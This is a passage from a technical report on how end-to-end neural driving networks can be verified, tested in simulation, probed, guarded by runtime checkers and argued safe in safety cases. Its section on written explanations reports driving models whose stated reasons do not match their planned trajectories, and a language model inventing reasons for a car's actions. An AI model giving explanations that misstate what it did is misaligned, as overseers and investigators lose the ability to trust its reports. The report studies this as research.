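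| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Label of one sign survives changes to its pixels | 0 proved, 36 disproved, of 45 |

The network's 138 million weights are impressive, but each of those 18 proofs covers a single photograph, and none shows that the network recognises dogs. The traffic sign results are more worrying for drivers. One of the three classifiers labels 96 percent of German test signs correctly, but no verifier could prove that any of the chosen signs would keep its label.

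Results for transformers, the architecture behind many newer driving models, are harder to interpret. The competition used two, which have about 70,000 weights each and classify roughly 60 percent of images correctly. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best verifier reported 123. Kaulen and colleagues warn that this test would rarely expose a false proof, because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 has about 10 billion weights, more than 100,000 times as many as either transformer in the competition.

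Even a proof from a good verifier can be wrong. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control system, the competition's winner proved 34, while two rivals disproved 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one property was both proved and disproved. Rounding is the likely cause. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a case right on the limit can fall either way. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier as incorrect or unsupported, and they hope eventually to require proofs that a second program can check. The tools are improving quickly, though. Two researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write the runner-up over two months, and it had no incorrect answers.

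### Steering through fog that nobody drove through

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this kind of proof to end-to-end driving. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 from one front camera, two for a highway and two for a city road with tighter corners. For each road, one network learned only from images of clear conditions, and the other also learned from images showing fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Separate software held the car's speed at 20 miles an hour.

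To define X, the researchers rendered the road twice from exactly the same camera position, once clear and once in fog, and blended the two images:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

One number therefore sets the strength of the fog, as in the invented example. They did the same for night and low sun.

To define Y, they worked out how large a steering error the car could absorb. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At speed v, a constant steering error Δ (in radians) moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

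v²T²Δ / 2L

in T seconds. With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres if Δ is about 0.84 degrees. The network passes if fog shifts its steering, averaged along the whole route, by no more than that from its steering on the clear images. It must pass for every combination of fog strengths, with a separate strength allowed at each camera position. The city road had 133 positions, so testing just ten strengths at each would take 10 to the power of 133 combinations. The verifier cut each range of strengths into 16 pieces and finished in minutes on one graphics processor.

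The researchers also drove three simulated laps with each network in each condition, at full strength.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| City road, clear images only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
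| City road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

The proof results match the driving results in 10 of the 12 cases, but the method is less reliable than that suggests. The researchers chose T by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the highway results are not a fully independent test, although they hold for a fairly wide range of T. The researchers reused the same T for the city road, where four of the six cases match.

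In the two cases that disagree, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from one position to the next, that push the average error to about 1.2 times the limit, so the verifier's result was not too conservative. Real fog can be patchy, but it is very unlikely to push the steering the same way at every position.

A bigger problem appears in two of the cases that agree. For the city network trained only on clear images, the average calculated error at full strength was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. It was larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at 41 percent fog and 1.87 times at 60 percent low sun. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence that failures can hide between test cases, which is plausible. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The calculation therefore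 didn't detect the failure that happened, and its verdict was right because of errors in conditions nobody had driven in. Averaging may explain this, because a long drift to the left and an equal drift to the right cancel out, even if either would take the car out of its lane. But when the researchers judged each network by its worst single frame, they rejected networks that drove cleanly.

The proof covers average steering on blended images, and the conclusion that the car will stay in its lane rests on an engineering estimate. The tested conditions are also limited. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it differently in every frame, and an equal blend of day and night images may not look much like dusk.

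### Why "no collision" is hard to state

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities, such as distances and speeds. A rule about an aircraft that comes too close is a set of limits on five numbers. For a network that receives camera pixels, stating the property "the car never hits a pedestrian" would require defining the set of all images with a pedestrian in the car's path, which nobody can do.

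Researchers usually avoid the problem by taking one photograph and considering every image that can be made by changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Ghalan and colleagues point out that if this set is large enough to include the same scene at night, it also includes images that no camera could form. A safe network might fail on those images, but shrinking the set to exclude them also excludes the night scene.

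It is also hard to prove that the network's steering commands won't cause a crash. Whether a car crashes depends on several seconds of driving, during which each command changes the next camera image. A proof would need a mathematical model of the car, the camera and everyone else on the road.

One of the competition's exercises suggests a way to avoid defining X in terms of pixels. A second network draws a picture of a vehicle ahead, given its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so X is again a range of five numbers. The property is that the distance estimated from the picture matches the distance given to the second network. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 such properties, disproving 12. But the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and a proof covers only what the second network can draw, which may not include a child in a yellow raincoat.

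### Driving through simulated scenarios

Simulation covers fewer inputs than a proof, but it can directly test whether the car hits anything. Engineers give the simulator the driving software and a scenario, and it records what the car does.

Researchers can script a scenario from scratch, or reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions and change something in it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* to test Alpamayo-1.5, which generates a short written reason before it plans a trajectory. In the CARLA simulator, they placed six kinds of stationary object 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car and rendered each scene again without the object, so that any systematic difference between the two plans comes from the object. In AlpaSim, which can replay reconstructed drives, they took a vehicle that had been travelling ahead of the car and stopped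 it at a point on its recorded path.

To measure coverage, engineers list what can vary, such as the weather, the car's speed and the type of obstacle, and count the combinations they have tried. Eight such parameters with ten values each give 100 million combinations. About 120 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, so a company could truthfully report complete pairwise coverage after an afternoon of simulation. Those scenarios might still miss Koopman's road worker with a stop sign, because that case depends on the combination of the person, the sign and how the person is holding it. Coverage also counts only the parameters that someone thought to list. If clothing isn't one of them, a test can reach full coverage without including anyone in a yellow raincoat.

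A simulator can look realistic and still be misleading. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's own foggy images fairly well. They abandoned the formula because their network reacted far more strongly to its fog than to the rendered fog. Cercola and colleagues trained a small obstacle detector on Alpamayo's internal signals in CARLA and found that it stopped working in AlpaSim. Since results can fail to carry over between simulators, a company needs to show that its own results carry over to the road. It could recreate real drives in the simulator and check that the network plans the same thing in each drive and its recreation, which is a better test than whether the images look right.

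### Good scores on recorded drives

A simpler test uses a recorded drive instead of a simulator. The network receives the recorded frames, and a program measures how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. This is called open-loop evaluation because the plan never affects the next frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulated car follows the plan and the network receives the resulting view.

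Open-loop scores can hide errors that build up. Suppose a network lets the car drift 5 centimetres to the left every second. On a recording, each new frame puts the car back where the human had it, so every plan looks nearly perfect. In a closed loop, the car is 1.5 metres off course after half a minute, in a position rare in its training data. Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop distances often fail to measure whether a network avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. Newer benchmarks try to fix this. Bench2Drive, for example, uses closed-loop simulation, while WOD-E2E focuses on rare situations and scores plans partly by human raters' preferences.

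Recordings also contain very few of the moments that matter most, because good drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. In other recordings, they found 273 moments with a stationary object near the car's path, mostly vehicles parked at the kerb. In those moments, 2.5 percent of Alpamayo's plans passed through the object, compared with 58.1 percent in the CARLA scenes built to require braking.

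Those results are open-loop, so Alpamayo might have corrected its plan as the car got closer. In AlpaSim's closed-loop tests, there were 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. It slowed somewhat but hit the vehicle in 13 of them. Another model, VaVAM, had much better open-loop scores on a set of recorded scenes, but in the closed loop it crashed as often as Alpamayo and left the road in most runs. When VaVAM received the same frame repeatedly, its plans stopped passing through obstacles because they were too short to reach them.

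### Finding the obstacle inside the network

A failed scenario shows that the car didn't brake enough, but not why. One common tool is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) surveys these maps and related methods, including attention maps, which show how heavily the network weights each part of the image. A bright patch over the stopped vehicle would suggest that the vehicle influenced the plan, but not that its influence was strong enough.

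Cercola and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal signals to test what information they contain. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe scored the obstacle scene higher 99.8 percent of the time. Yet the network's plans ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. The network contained information about the obstacle, but that information had too little effect on the plan. A probe alone can't show whether a network uses the information it contains.

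The researchers removed one input at a time to find out what the plan did depend on. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On the recorded drives, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the obstacle, so Alpamayo was mostly continuing at the speed the car was already going.

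Based on this diagnosis, the researchers left the weights alone and added a penalty, during planning, for any trajectory that didn't stop short of the obstacle. Collisions in the 24 AlpaSim scenes fell from 13 to none. The explanation helped prevent a failure, but only in simulation and with the obstacle's exact position supplied. Any automatic brake with that information might have done as well. When the position came from Alpamayo's own signals instead, the share of plans that hit obstacles at new CARLA sites still fell from 65.0 to 11.7 percent. In AlpaSim, however, even a retrained detector struggled to tell a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The diagnosis was most useful for showing what to repair, because engineers who saw only the crashes might have spent months training the network to detect obstacles it already detected.

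### Explanations in words

Written reasons for a network's decisions would be the most convenient documentation, because anyone can read them. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that read a 35 mph sign as 85 after security researchers put a sticker on the sign. If the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger might have intervened. They also suggest that a log of reasons could help investigators after a crash with no witnesses. Both uses depend on the reasons being accurate.

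Their own small experiment was not encouraging. They showed driving videos to a separate language model and asked it why the car had acted as it did. When a car drove through a red light, the model answered that the light had turned green. When a car was turning right and they asked why it was turning left, the model invented a reason for the left turn. The questions were deliberately tricky, and the model had no access to the software driving the car, so it could only guess.

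Some driving models generate a reason first and then plan from it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them by editing the reasons, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". It measured how much further the trajectory moved than it did after a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had 14 to 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, it had about 3 percent on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16 percent. Those two models needed some text to plan normally, but its meaning made little difference.

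Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car went in the direction given in its reason. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may understate Alpamayo's consistency, because they judged direction by where the trajectory ended, and a car that nudges right around a truck on a left-hand bend can easily end up on the left. However, Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch with braking. When they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthways to broadside, the share of Alpamayo's reasons that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 41 centimetres.

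AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, even though rewriting the text barely changes the trajectory. The text and the trajectory probably both come from the same internal signals. Text like this can still help people anticipate what the car will do, but nobody knows whether it will predict the car's direction as well in an unfamiliar scene, when people would most need the explanation.

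The way developers produce training data may be part of the problem. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes software that works out what a car did from a recorded trajectory, including the following six seconds, and then prompts language models for a reason that fits. The data does not include the driver's actual reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, warns that such explanations can be coherent without any causal link to the decision.

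When Manalu and colleagues erased an object mentioned in a model's written reason for its trajectory, the new reasons no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the scene, but the trajectory did not always follow the new reason. None of these experiments tested the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars, although both companies could run the same tests and publish the results.

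### What partial knowledge can permit

| Method | What it can document today | Main gap | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | That a small network keeps an output within limits for every input in a narrow set | Realistic images and collisions are hard to define | Allow one function in the proved conditions |
| Closed-loop simulation | How often the complete software fails in listed scenarios | Unlisted scenarios, and differences from the road | Allow road trials, or exclude conditions in which it fails |
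| Open-loop evaluation | How closely plans match those of human drivers | Dangerous moments, and errors that build up | Reject a poor network early |
| Probes and changes to inputs | What information a network holds, and what moves its plan | Covers only the questions someone asks | Require a specific repair or safeguard |
| Written reasons | How often the stated action matches the real one | May not reflect the cause | Help an investigation, alongside other evidence |

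Opponents of a ban can object that full mechanistic understanding of a network is an impossible standard, and on this evidence they are right, at least for now. Researchers can explain why Alpamayo fails to brake for one kind of obstacle, but they are far from able to predict everything it will do, and nobody can prove much about even a network a thousandth of its size.

But a regulator with limited knowledge can still give limited permission, as it does when it lets a learner drive only under supervision. If there is a convincing proof about a network's steering in fog, the regulator could let the network steer on the road and at the speed the proof covers, while other software controls the brakes. Companies that want to run robotaxis across a whole city would find such a narrow permission nearly useless. They would also need a driving record, since none of these methods can measure how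 often a car will crash on real roads.

Inspection is better at justifying restrictions than permissions. One finding like Alpamayo's is reason enough to require a separate braking system, but a thousand successful scenarios can't guarantee that the car will brake in the next one. Inspection is also a faster way to check software changes than counting crashes on the road. Engineers can repeat a proof like the one for the steering networks in minutes, and can rerun simulated scenarios before releasing an update, whereas a rise in serious crashes can take years of driving to detect.

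## Letting separate software check the network

Nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is safe, so many engineers put a smaller program, called a runtime guard, between the network and the car's controls and try to make the guard trustworthy instead. A car with a well-documented guard would be allowed even under the strict reading of the proposed ban.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the basic design, Simplex, in 2001. Two controllers run side by side. One, which can be a neural network, performs very well but is hard to verify. The other is simpler, and engineers have checked it thoroughly. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain that the designer works out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simpler controller can always keep the system out of danger. The complex controller is in charge inside that region, and the simpler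 one takes over at its edge. For a car approaching a wall, the edge is the last point at which braking would still stop it in time. The Boeing 777 similarly flies with a sophisticated controller, while a second one, which uses the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that the older design could handle.

### One control cycle

In a guarded car, the guard checks the network's proposals many times a second. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system in which the guard tests each trajectory the network proposes, and the car follows one that passes. If none passes, the software searches for a recovery trajectory and tests that too. If it still finds no acceptable trajectory, the car brakes.

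Other guards correct the final command instead of rejecting a whole trajectory. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached one to TFv6, an end-to-end network that drives in the CARLA simulator. TFv6 outputs a steering value and a value u, which is throttle minus brake and runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). It also outputs its planned path, the objects it has detected and a map of the scene. The guard reads these outputs and the radar signals, then applies five rules. Four of them limit u to keep the car from hitting obstacles on its path, speeding, running red lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. The fifth limits steering at high speed so that the tyres keep their grip.

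Suppose the car is doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a red light. The highest speed from which it can stop in a distance d, braking at a, is

v = √(2ad)

With a at 4 m/s², the maximum speed is 12.6 m/s, so the car is about 2.4 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling constant to get a limit on u. If the constant is 5 m/s, u can be at most −0.47, or roughly half braking. If the network outputs gentle acceleration, with u at 0.3, the guard changes u to −0.47 and leaves the steering alone. If the network is already braking harder than that, the guard changes nothing. In every case, the car gets the permitted command closest to the network's output, and engineers can look up which rule caused any change.

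Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on short simulated routes with rare hazards. When the objects and layouts were unfamiliar, the network completed 70.7 percent of routes cleanly without the guard and 81.3 percent with it. On familiar versions of the same routes, the guard lowered this rate from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. The guard reduced every type of collision but slowed the car.

| Share of routes on which the car | Network alone | With the guard |
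|---|---|---|
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit part of the scenery | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The researchers took the unguarded network's scores from a public leaderboard instead of running it themselves, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Even so, roughly halving pedestrian collisions without changing the network's weights is good evidence for the approach, although the remaining collisions would be far too many for a real road.

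### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed one of the best-known sets of rules for a guard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

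The simplest rule concerns following another car. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

where

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car (zero if the formula gives a negative number)
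- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b₁ is the braking that the rear car guarantees once it has responded
- b₂ is the hardest braking the rule assumes of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The gap then has to be at least 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

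Now suppose another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 50 metres. The guard rejects any trajectory that would hold this gap at the same speed. The rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again. If the front car keeps its speed, the braking lasts only about a third of a second, because slowing from 25 to 23.8 m/s shortens the required gap to about 50 metres, and a passenger might hardly notice. But if the front car brakes as hard as it can right after cutting in, the guard can't prevent a crash. The rear car is 8 metres short of the distance it needs and could hit the front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

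Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any speed, a car that starts each journey at a safe distance and responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the assumed limit b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and a way to turn the proved model into code that keeps the guarantee.

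But the proof depends on assumed values that somebody has to choose. Changing only b₂ can reverse the guard's decision about the 50-metre gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe gap | Decision at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 45 m | Carry on |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | Brake |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | Brake |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 97 m | Brake |

A low value leaves the car unprotected if the front car has better brakes than the rule assumes. A very high value makes the car leave gaps large enough to hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values. That seems right, because the choice partly depends on how much risk and delay the public will accept.

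### Making the controller supply the evidence

The RSS formula takes the distance to the front car as an input, and that distance is harder to verify than the formula itself. Jackson and colleagues at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais argue that an ordinary guard can't meet all three of its requirements: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions across a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a simple guard that treats every lidar reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes. If it ignores scattered reflections, it may also ignore a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

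Their solution is to give the hard part to the main controller. For each action, it has to submit a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings that show the action is safe. To carry on driving, for example, it submits lidar points across the lane ahead. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the laser beam up to that distance. The controller leaves out the points it classifies as snowflakes, and the software it uses to identify them can be as complex as necessary.

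A small checker then tests whether every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, whether the points span the lane, and whether they are close enough together. If the largest permitted gap is 10 centimetres in each direction, an obstacle wider and taller than that, and closer than the stopping distance, must have reflected at least one beam. Including that point would fail the distance test, and omitting it would leave too large a gap. The check therefore doesn't depend on the controller identifying snow correctly. In the full design the sensor also signs its readings so that the controller can't fabricate any, but the lidar experiments didn't include this step.

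The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker correctly let the car continue. They also used plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles. The checker found the gaps and did not let the car continue. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the controller. The team proved by hand that those 32 lines carry out the tests correctly, and used a program to check the geometry for rows of up to about 100 points.

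A second checker compared proposed lane markings with the camera image. On recorded drives with comma.ai's openpilot software, it caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car. The checker also rejected correct lanes when the paint was faded or other cars hid the lines.

The lidar checker's guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover a tall pole thinner than the permitted gap, and the checker can't tell a paper bag from a rock. Certified Control also requires a controller that can give evidence for its actions, which an end-to-end network that outputs only steering commands can't do. The network's makers would have to add a component to find that evidence, or accept that the car will often stop.

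### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another type of guard checks whether the network is dealing with something unlike its training data, rather than testing the action. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. One example is in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), a set of tools from the German research institute fortiss. During training, the software records which of the network's units are active for each image, as a pattern of ones and zeros. On the road, it raises a warning if the current pattern doesn't match any it recorded. A version of the toolkit helped Audi assess part of a level 3 highway system.

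Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the monitor catches errors or raises false alarms. Both rates matter because the monitor can flag a correct decision that produces an unfamiliar pattern, or miss an error that produces a familiar one. If a network mistakes a child in a yellow raincoat for a road sign, its units may well show the pattern they show for ordinary road signs, and the monitor would give no warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists alternatives, including monitors that try to reconstruct the input and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning, and others that look for signs of failure in the network's internal signals. It also proposes one that checks whether a model's trajectory matches its written reason. But Guan and colleagues warn that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. These monitors are useful for slowing the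 car down or calling for help, but they can't replace a check on the action itself.

### Guards in production vehicles

Several companies now say that their vehicles have a separate safety layer. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, which has a level 2 driver assistance system, NVIDIA combines an end-to-end network with a "parallel classical safety stack". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. According to TechDefused, the evaluator decides which of the two stacks drives at any moment, which would make the design similar to Simplex. The end-to-end network comes from Alpamayo, the same family as the research model that often failed to brake for stopped vehicles in simulation, so safety may depend a lot on how well the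 evaluator chooses. None of these accounts explains how it chooses.

Zoox has an extra layer that independently checks the main system's planned trajectory for collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). Driverless truck companies take a similar approach. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that Einride combines learned navigation with a deterministic safety component, which always gives the same output for the same input. Torc, which introduced its current design in 2025, adds hand-coded "heuristic guardrails" and calls them inherently verifiable. They are verifiable in the sense that an engineer can read them, but they can still be wrong.

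Aurora writes traffic laws, such as stopping at red lights, into its system as firm rules and lets the system learn the rest from expert drivers. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says that companies without such a framework will end up patching their networks' outputs one mistake at a time. Truckers News' *Aurora Innovation’s driverless truck hits the highways of Texas* reports that the company credits this approach with helping it complete the safety case for its driverless trucks. Aurora's description doesn't make clear whether a separate component enforces the laws, as a bar on direct control would require.

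All these companies have a commercial reason to advertise a safety layer. Their public descriptions show that the idea has moved beyond research, but they leave out how often the layers intervene and how many dangerous plans they miss.

### When the guard fails too

A guard's weakest point is usually its information about the road. The collision rule that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues wrote partly avoids this, because radar can detect a solid object in the car's path even if the network cannot identify it. In one test the network drove towards a painted wall that it mistook for open road, and the guard stopped the car. The same rule would brake for the child in the yellow raincoat once the child was in the road. But the pedestrian rule is supposed to slow the car earlier, while the child is still at the kerb, and it works only if something has recognised the child as a pedestrian. The penalty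 that stopped Alpamayo's collisions in simulation had a similar weakness, since it worked best when the software received the obstacle's exact position.

If the guard and the network share a source of information, they can fail together. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once every 10 million miles. But if 5 percent of the dangerous plans come from an error that also makes the guard miss them, one gets through about every 200,000 miles, or 50 times as often.

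Waymo's validation layer could have this weakness, since it may rely on signals from the same model that generates the trajectories. Zoox calls its layer independent, but an older job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, says its collision avoidance system detects obstacles with a mixture of geometric methods and deep learning. Using a second network may be reasonable, particularly if it has different sensors and training data, but the company then has to measure how often both networks fail on the same scene.

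Checking software also misses errors that its rules don't cover. Waymo's is supposed to enforce traffic laws, yet the company's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo hasn't said whether the software lacked a suitable rule, received wrong information or failed for some other reason.

More rules would catch more mistakes, but they would also block more good driving. Urmson gives the example of changing lanes on a busy freeway, where a truck may have to take a slightly too small gap when the car behind seems to be making room. A strict distance rule would forbid this, and the truck might miss its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards check whether the next manoeuvre is safe, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A car that refuses every gap is safe in a narrow sense, but it may block an ambulance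 or tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

The usual fallback, braking, can also be dangerous. Guan and colleagues warn that frequent emergency braking may cause rear-end crashes, and a car that stops on a level crossing or in a fast lane at night is in serious danger. When the network planned a route into the oncoming lane that left no allowed command, the guard on TFv6 stopped the car. The simulator counted this as a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road it could leave the car facing traffic. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its emergency braking doesn't have to pass the test that other manoeuvres do. The second controller in a Boeing 777 can keep flying the plane, but many cars have no better fallback than stopping.

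### What a guard saves, and what it needs

Suppose a regulator will accept one dangerous action every 10 million miles, and a guard misses 5 percent of the dangerous plans it receives. The network can then propose one dangerous plan every 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, the company could demonstrate that rate with 1.5 million miles in which the network proposed nothing dangerous, instead of the 30 million it would need without the guard.

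But the company also has to show that the guard misses no more than 5 percent of dangerous plans. To be 95 percent confident of that, it needs to see the guard catch 60 in a row. A network that proposes one every 500,000 miles would take 30 million miles to produce 60, so with road evidence alone, the guard doesn't reduce the driving needed. It does so only if engineers can establish its reliability another way, by proving that it works or by giving it thousands of bad plans in simulation. This is why the guard's simplicity matters so much. The bad plans also have to resemble the network's real mistakes, including the perception errors behind them, or the test will miss failures that the network and the guard share.

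With a guard of this kind, nobody has to explain why the network chose a particular trajectory when the guard's rules cover the danger. Retraining is also easier to manage, because a proof about the 32-line checker still holds after the network's weights change. However, a guard that reads the network's own object detections, as the one on TFv6 does, would need new tests after retraining. For anything outside the rules, such as interpreting a police officer's gestures, the company still needs a record of how the network behaves.

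The guard's documentation would have to include its rules, the values it assumes and the source of its information, including every component it shares with the network. It would also have to show how often the guard misses dangerous plans and blocks safe ones in each of the car's operating conditions, and what the fallback does where stopping is unsafe. Guan and colleagues want researchers to report what triggers a guard, how often it intervenes and how it affects the car's progress. They also warn that a guard can hide a network's weaknesses, so a company should record every plan the guard rejects. If rejections suddenly become more common after an update, the network has probably got worse, even if the car hasn't hit anything.

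## What documents would be enough, and what the law asks for

To enforce the proposed bar, a regulator would have to decide when a neural network's behaviour counts as well documented. Companies use different networks and guards in different cities, so they need different evidence, and a fixed list of tests, though the simplest standard, would not suit them all. Most engineers and regulators in this field prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases predate driverless cars. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

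### Pedestrians at night

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until engineers can test each one. Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h, in dry or wet weather but not in fog or snow. Each car has an end-to-end network and a radar-based guard. One of the company's main claims is that at night, in these conditions, its cars injure pedestrians less often than human drivers do. It might support the claim as follows (the company and its results are invented).

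| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network notices pedestrians near the road from at least 30 metres away | 3,000 encounters from night-time recordings, with no late detections |
| Once the network notices a pedestrian, the car gives way | 20,000 closed-loop simulations, plus repeats of some on a test track |
| If the network fails, the guard brakes in time | A proof of the braking rule, and 60 staged failures, all of which the guard caught |
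| The car slows down or stops if it leaves its operating conditions | Track tests with artificial fog and with the street lights off |
| The company finds and repairs failures after release | Records of past reports, repairs and repeat tests |

The figure of 30 metres comes from the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs

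13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres

and the company has added a small margin.

Together, the results also have to support the main claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path at night once every 2,000 miles, a network that only just meets that limit would fail to detect one every 2 million miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles, so the network alone might do worse. If the guard catches 95 percent of the failures, one would get through every 40 million miles, which would support the claim.

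Then an assessor asks how the company found its 3,000 encounters. It had too many recordings for people to watch, so it used the car's own network to search them for pedestrians. The sample would include people the network detected too late but omit anyone it never detected, which is the most dangerous failure. Safety engineers call such a discovery a defeater. It removes the support for the main claim, because nobody now knows how many failures reach the guard, but it doesn't prove that the cars are dangerous. To repair the argument, the company could have people watch a random sample of the recordings, or search them again with software that relies on lidar.

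The assessor might also find that only 40 of the 3,000 pedestrians used wheelchairs. Forty successes in a row are only enough to support a claim that the failure rate for wheelchair users is below about 7 percent, so the company knows much less about the danger to them than about the danger to pedestrians overall.

The argument for the bar is that accumulated miles are not enough, which leaves open what else a company could provide. A safety case is a reasonable answer. It includes the driving record, along with proofs about the guard, tests of chosen situations, and reasons to think those tests resemble real driving conditions. An outsider can challenge each part separately.

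### What the standards add for learned software

ISO 26262 is a poor fit for learned software because it assumes engineers can fully specify what a component must do. Three newer documents are meant to address this problem.

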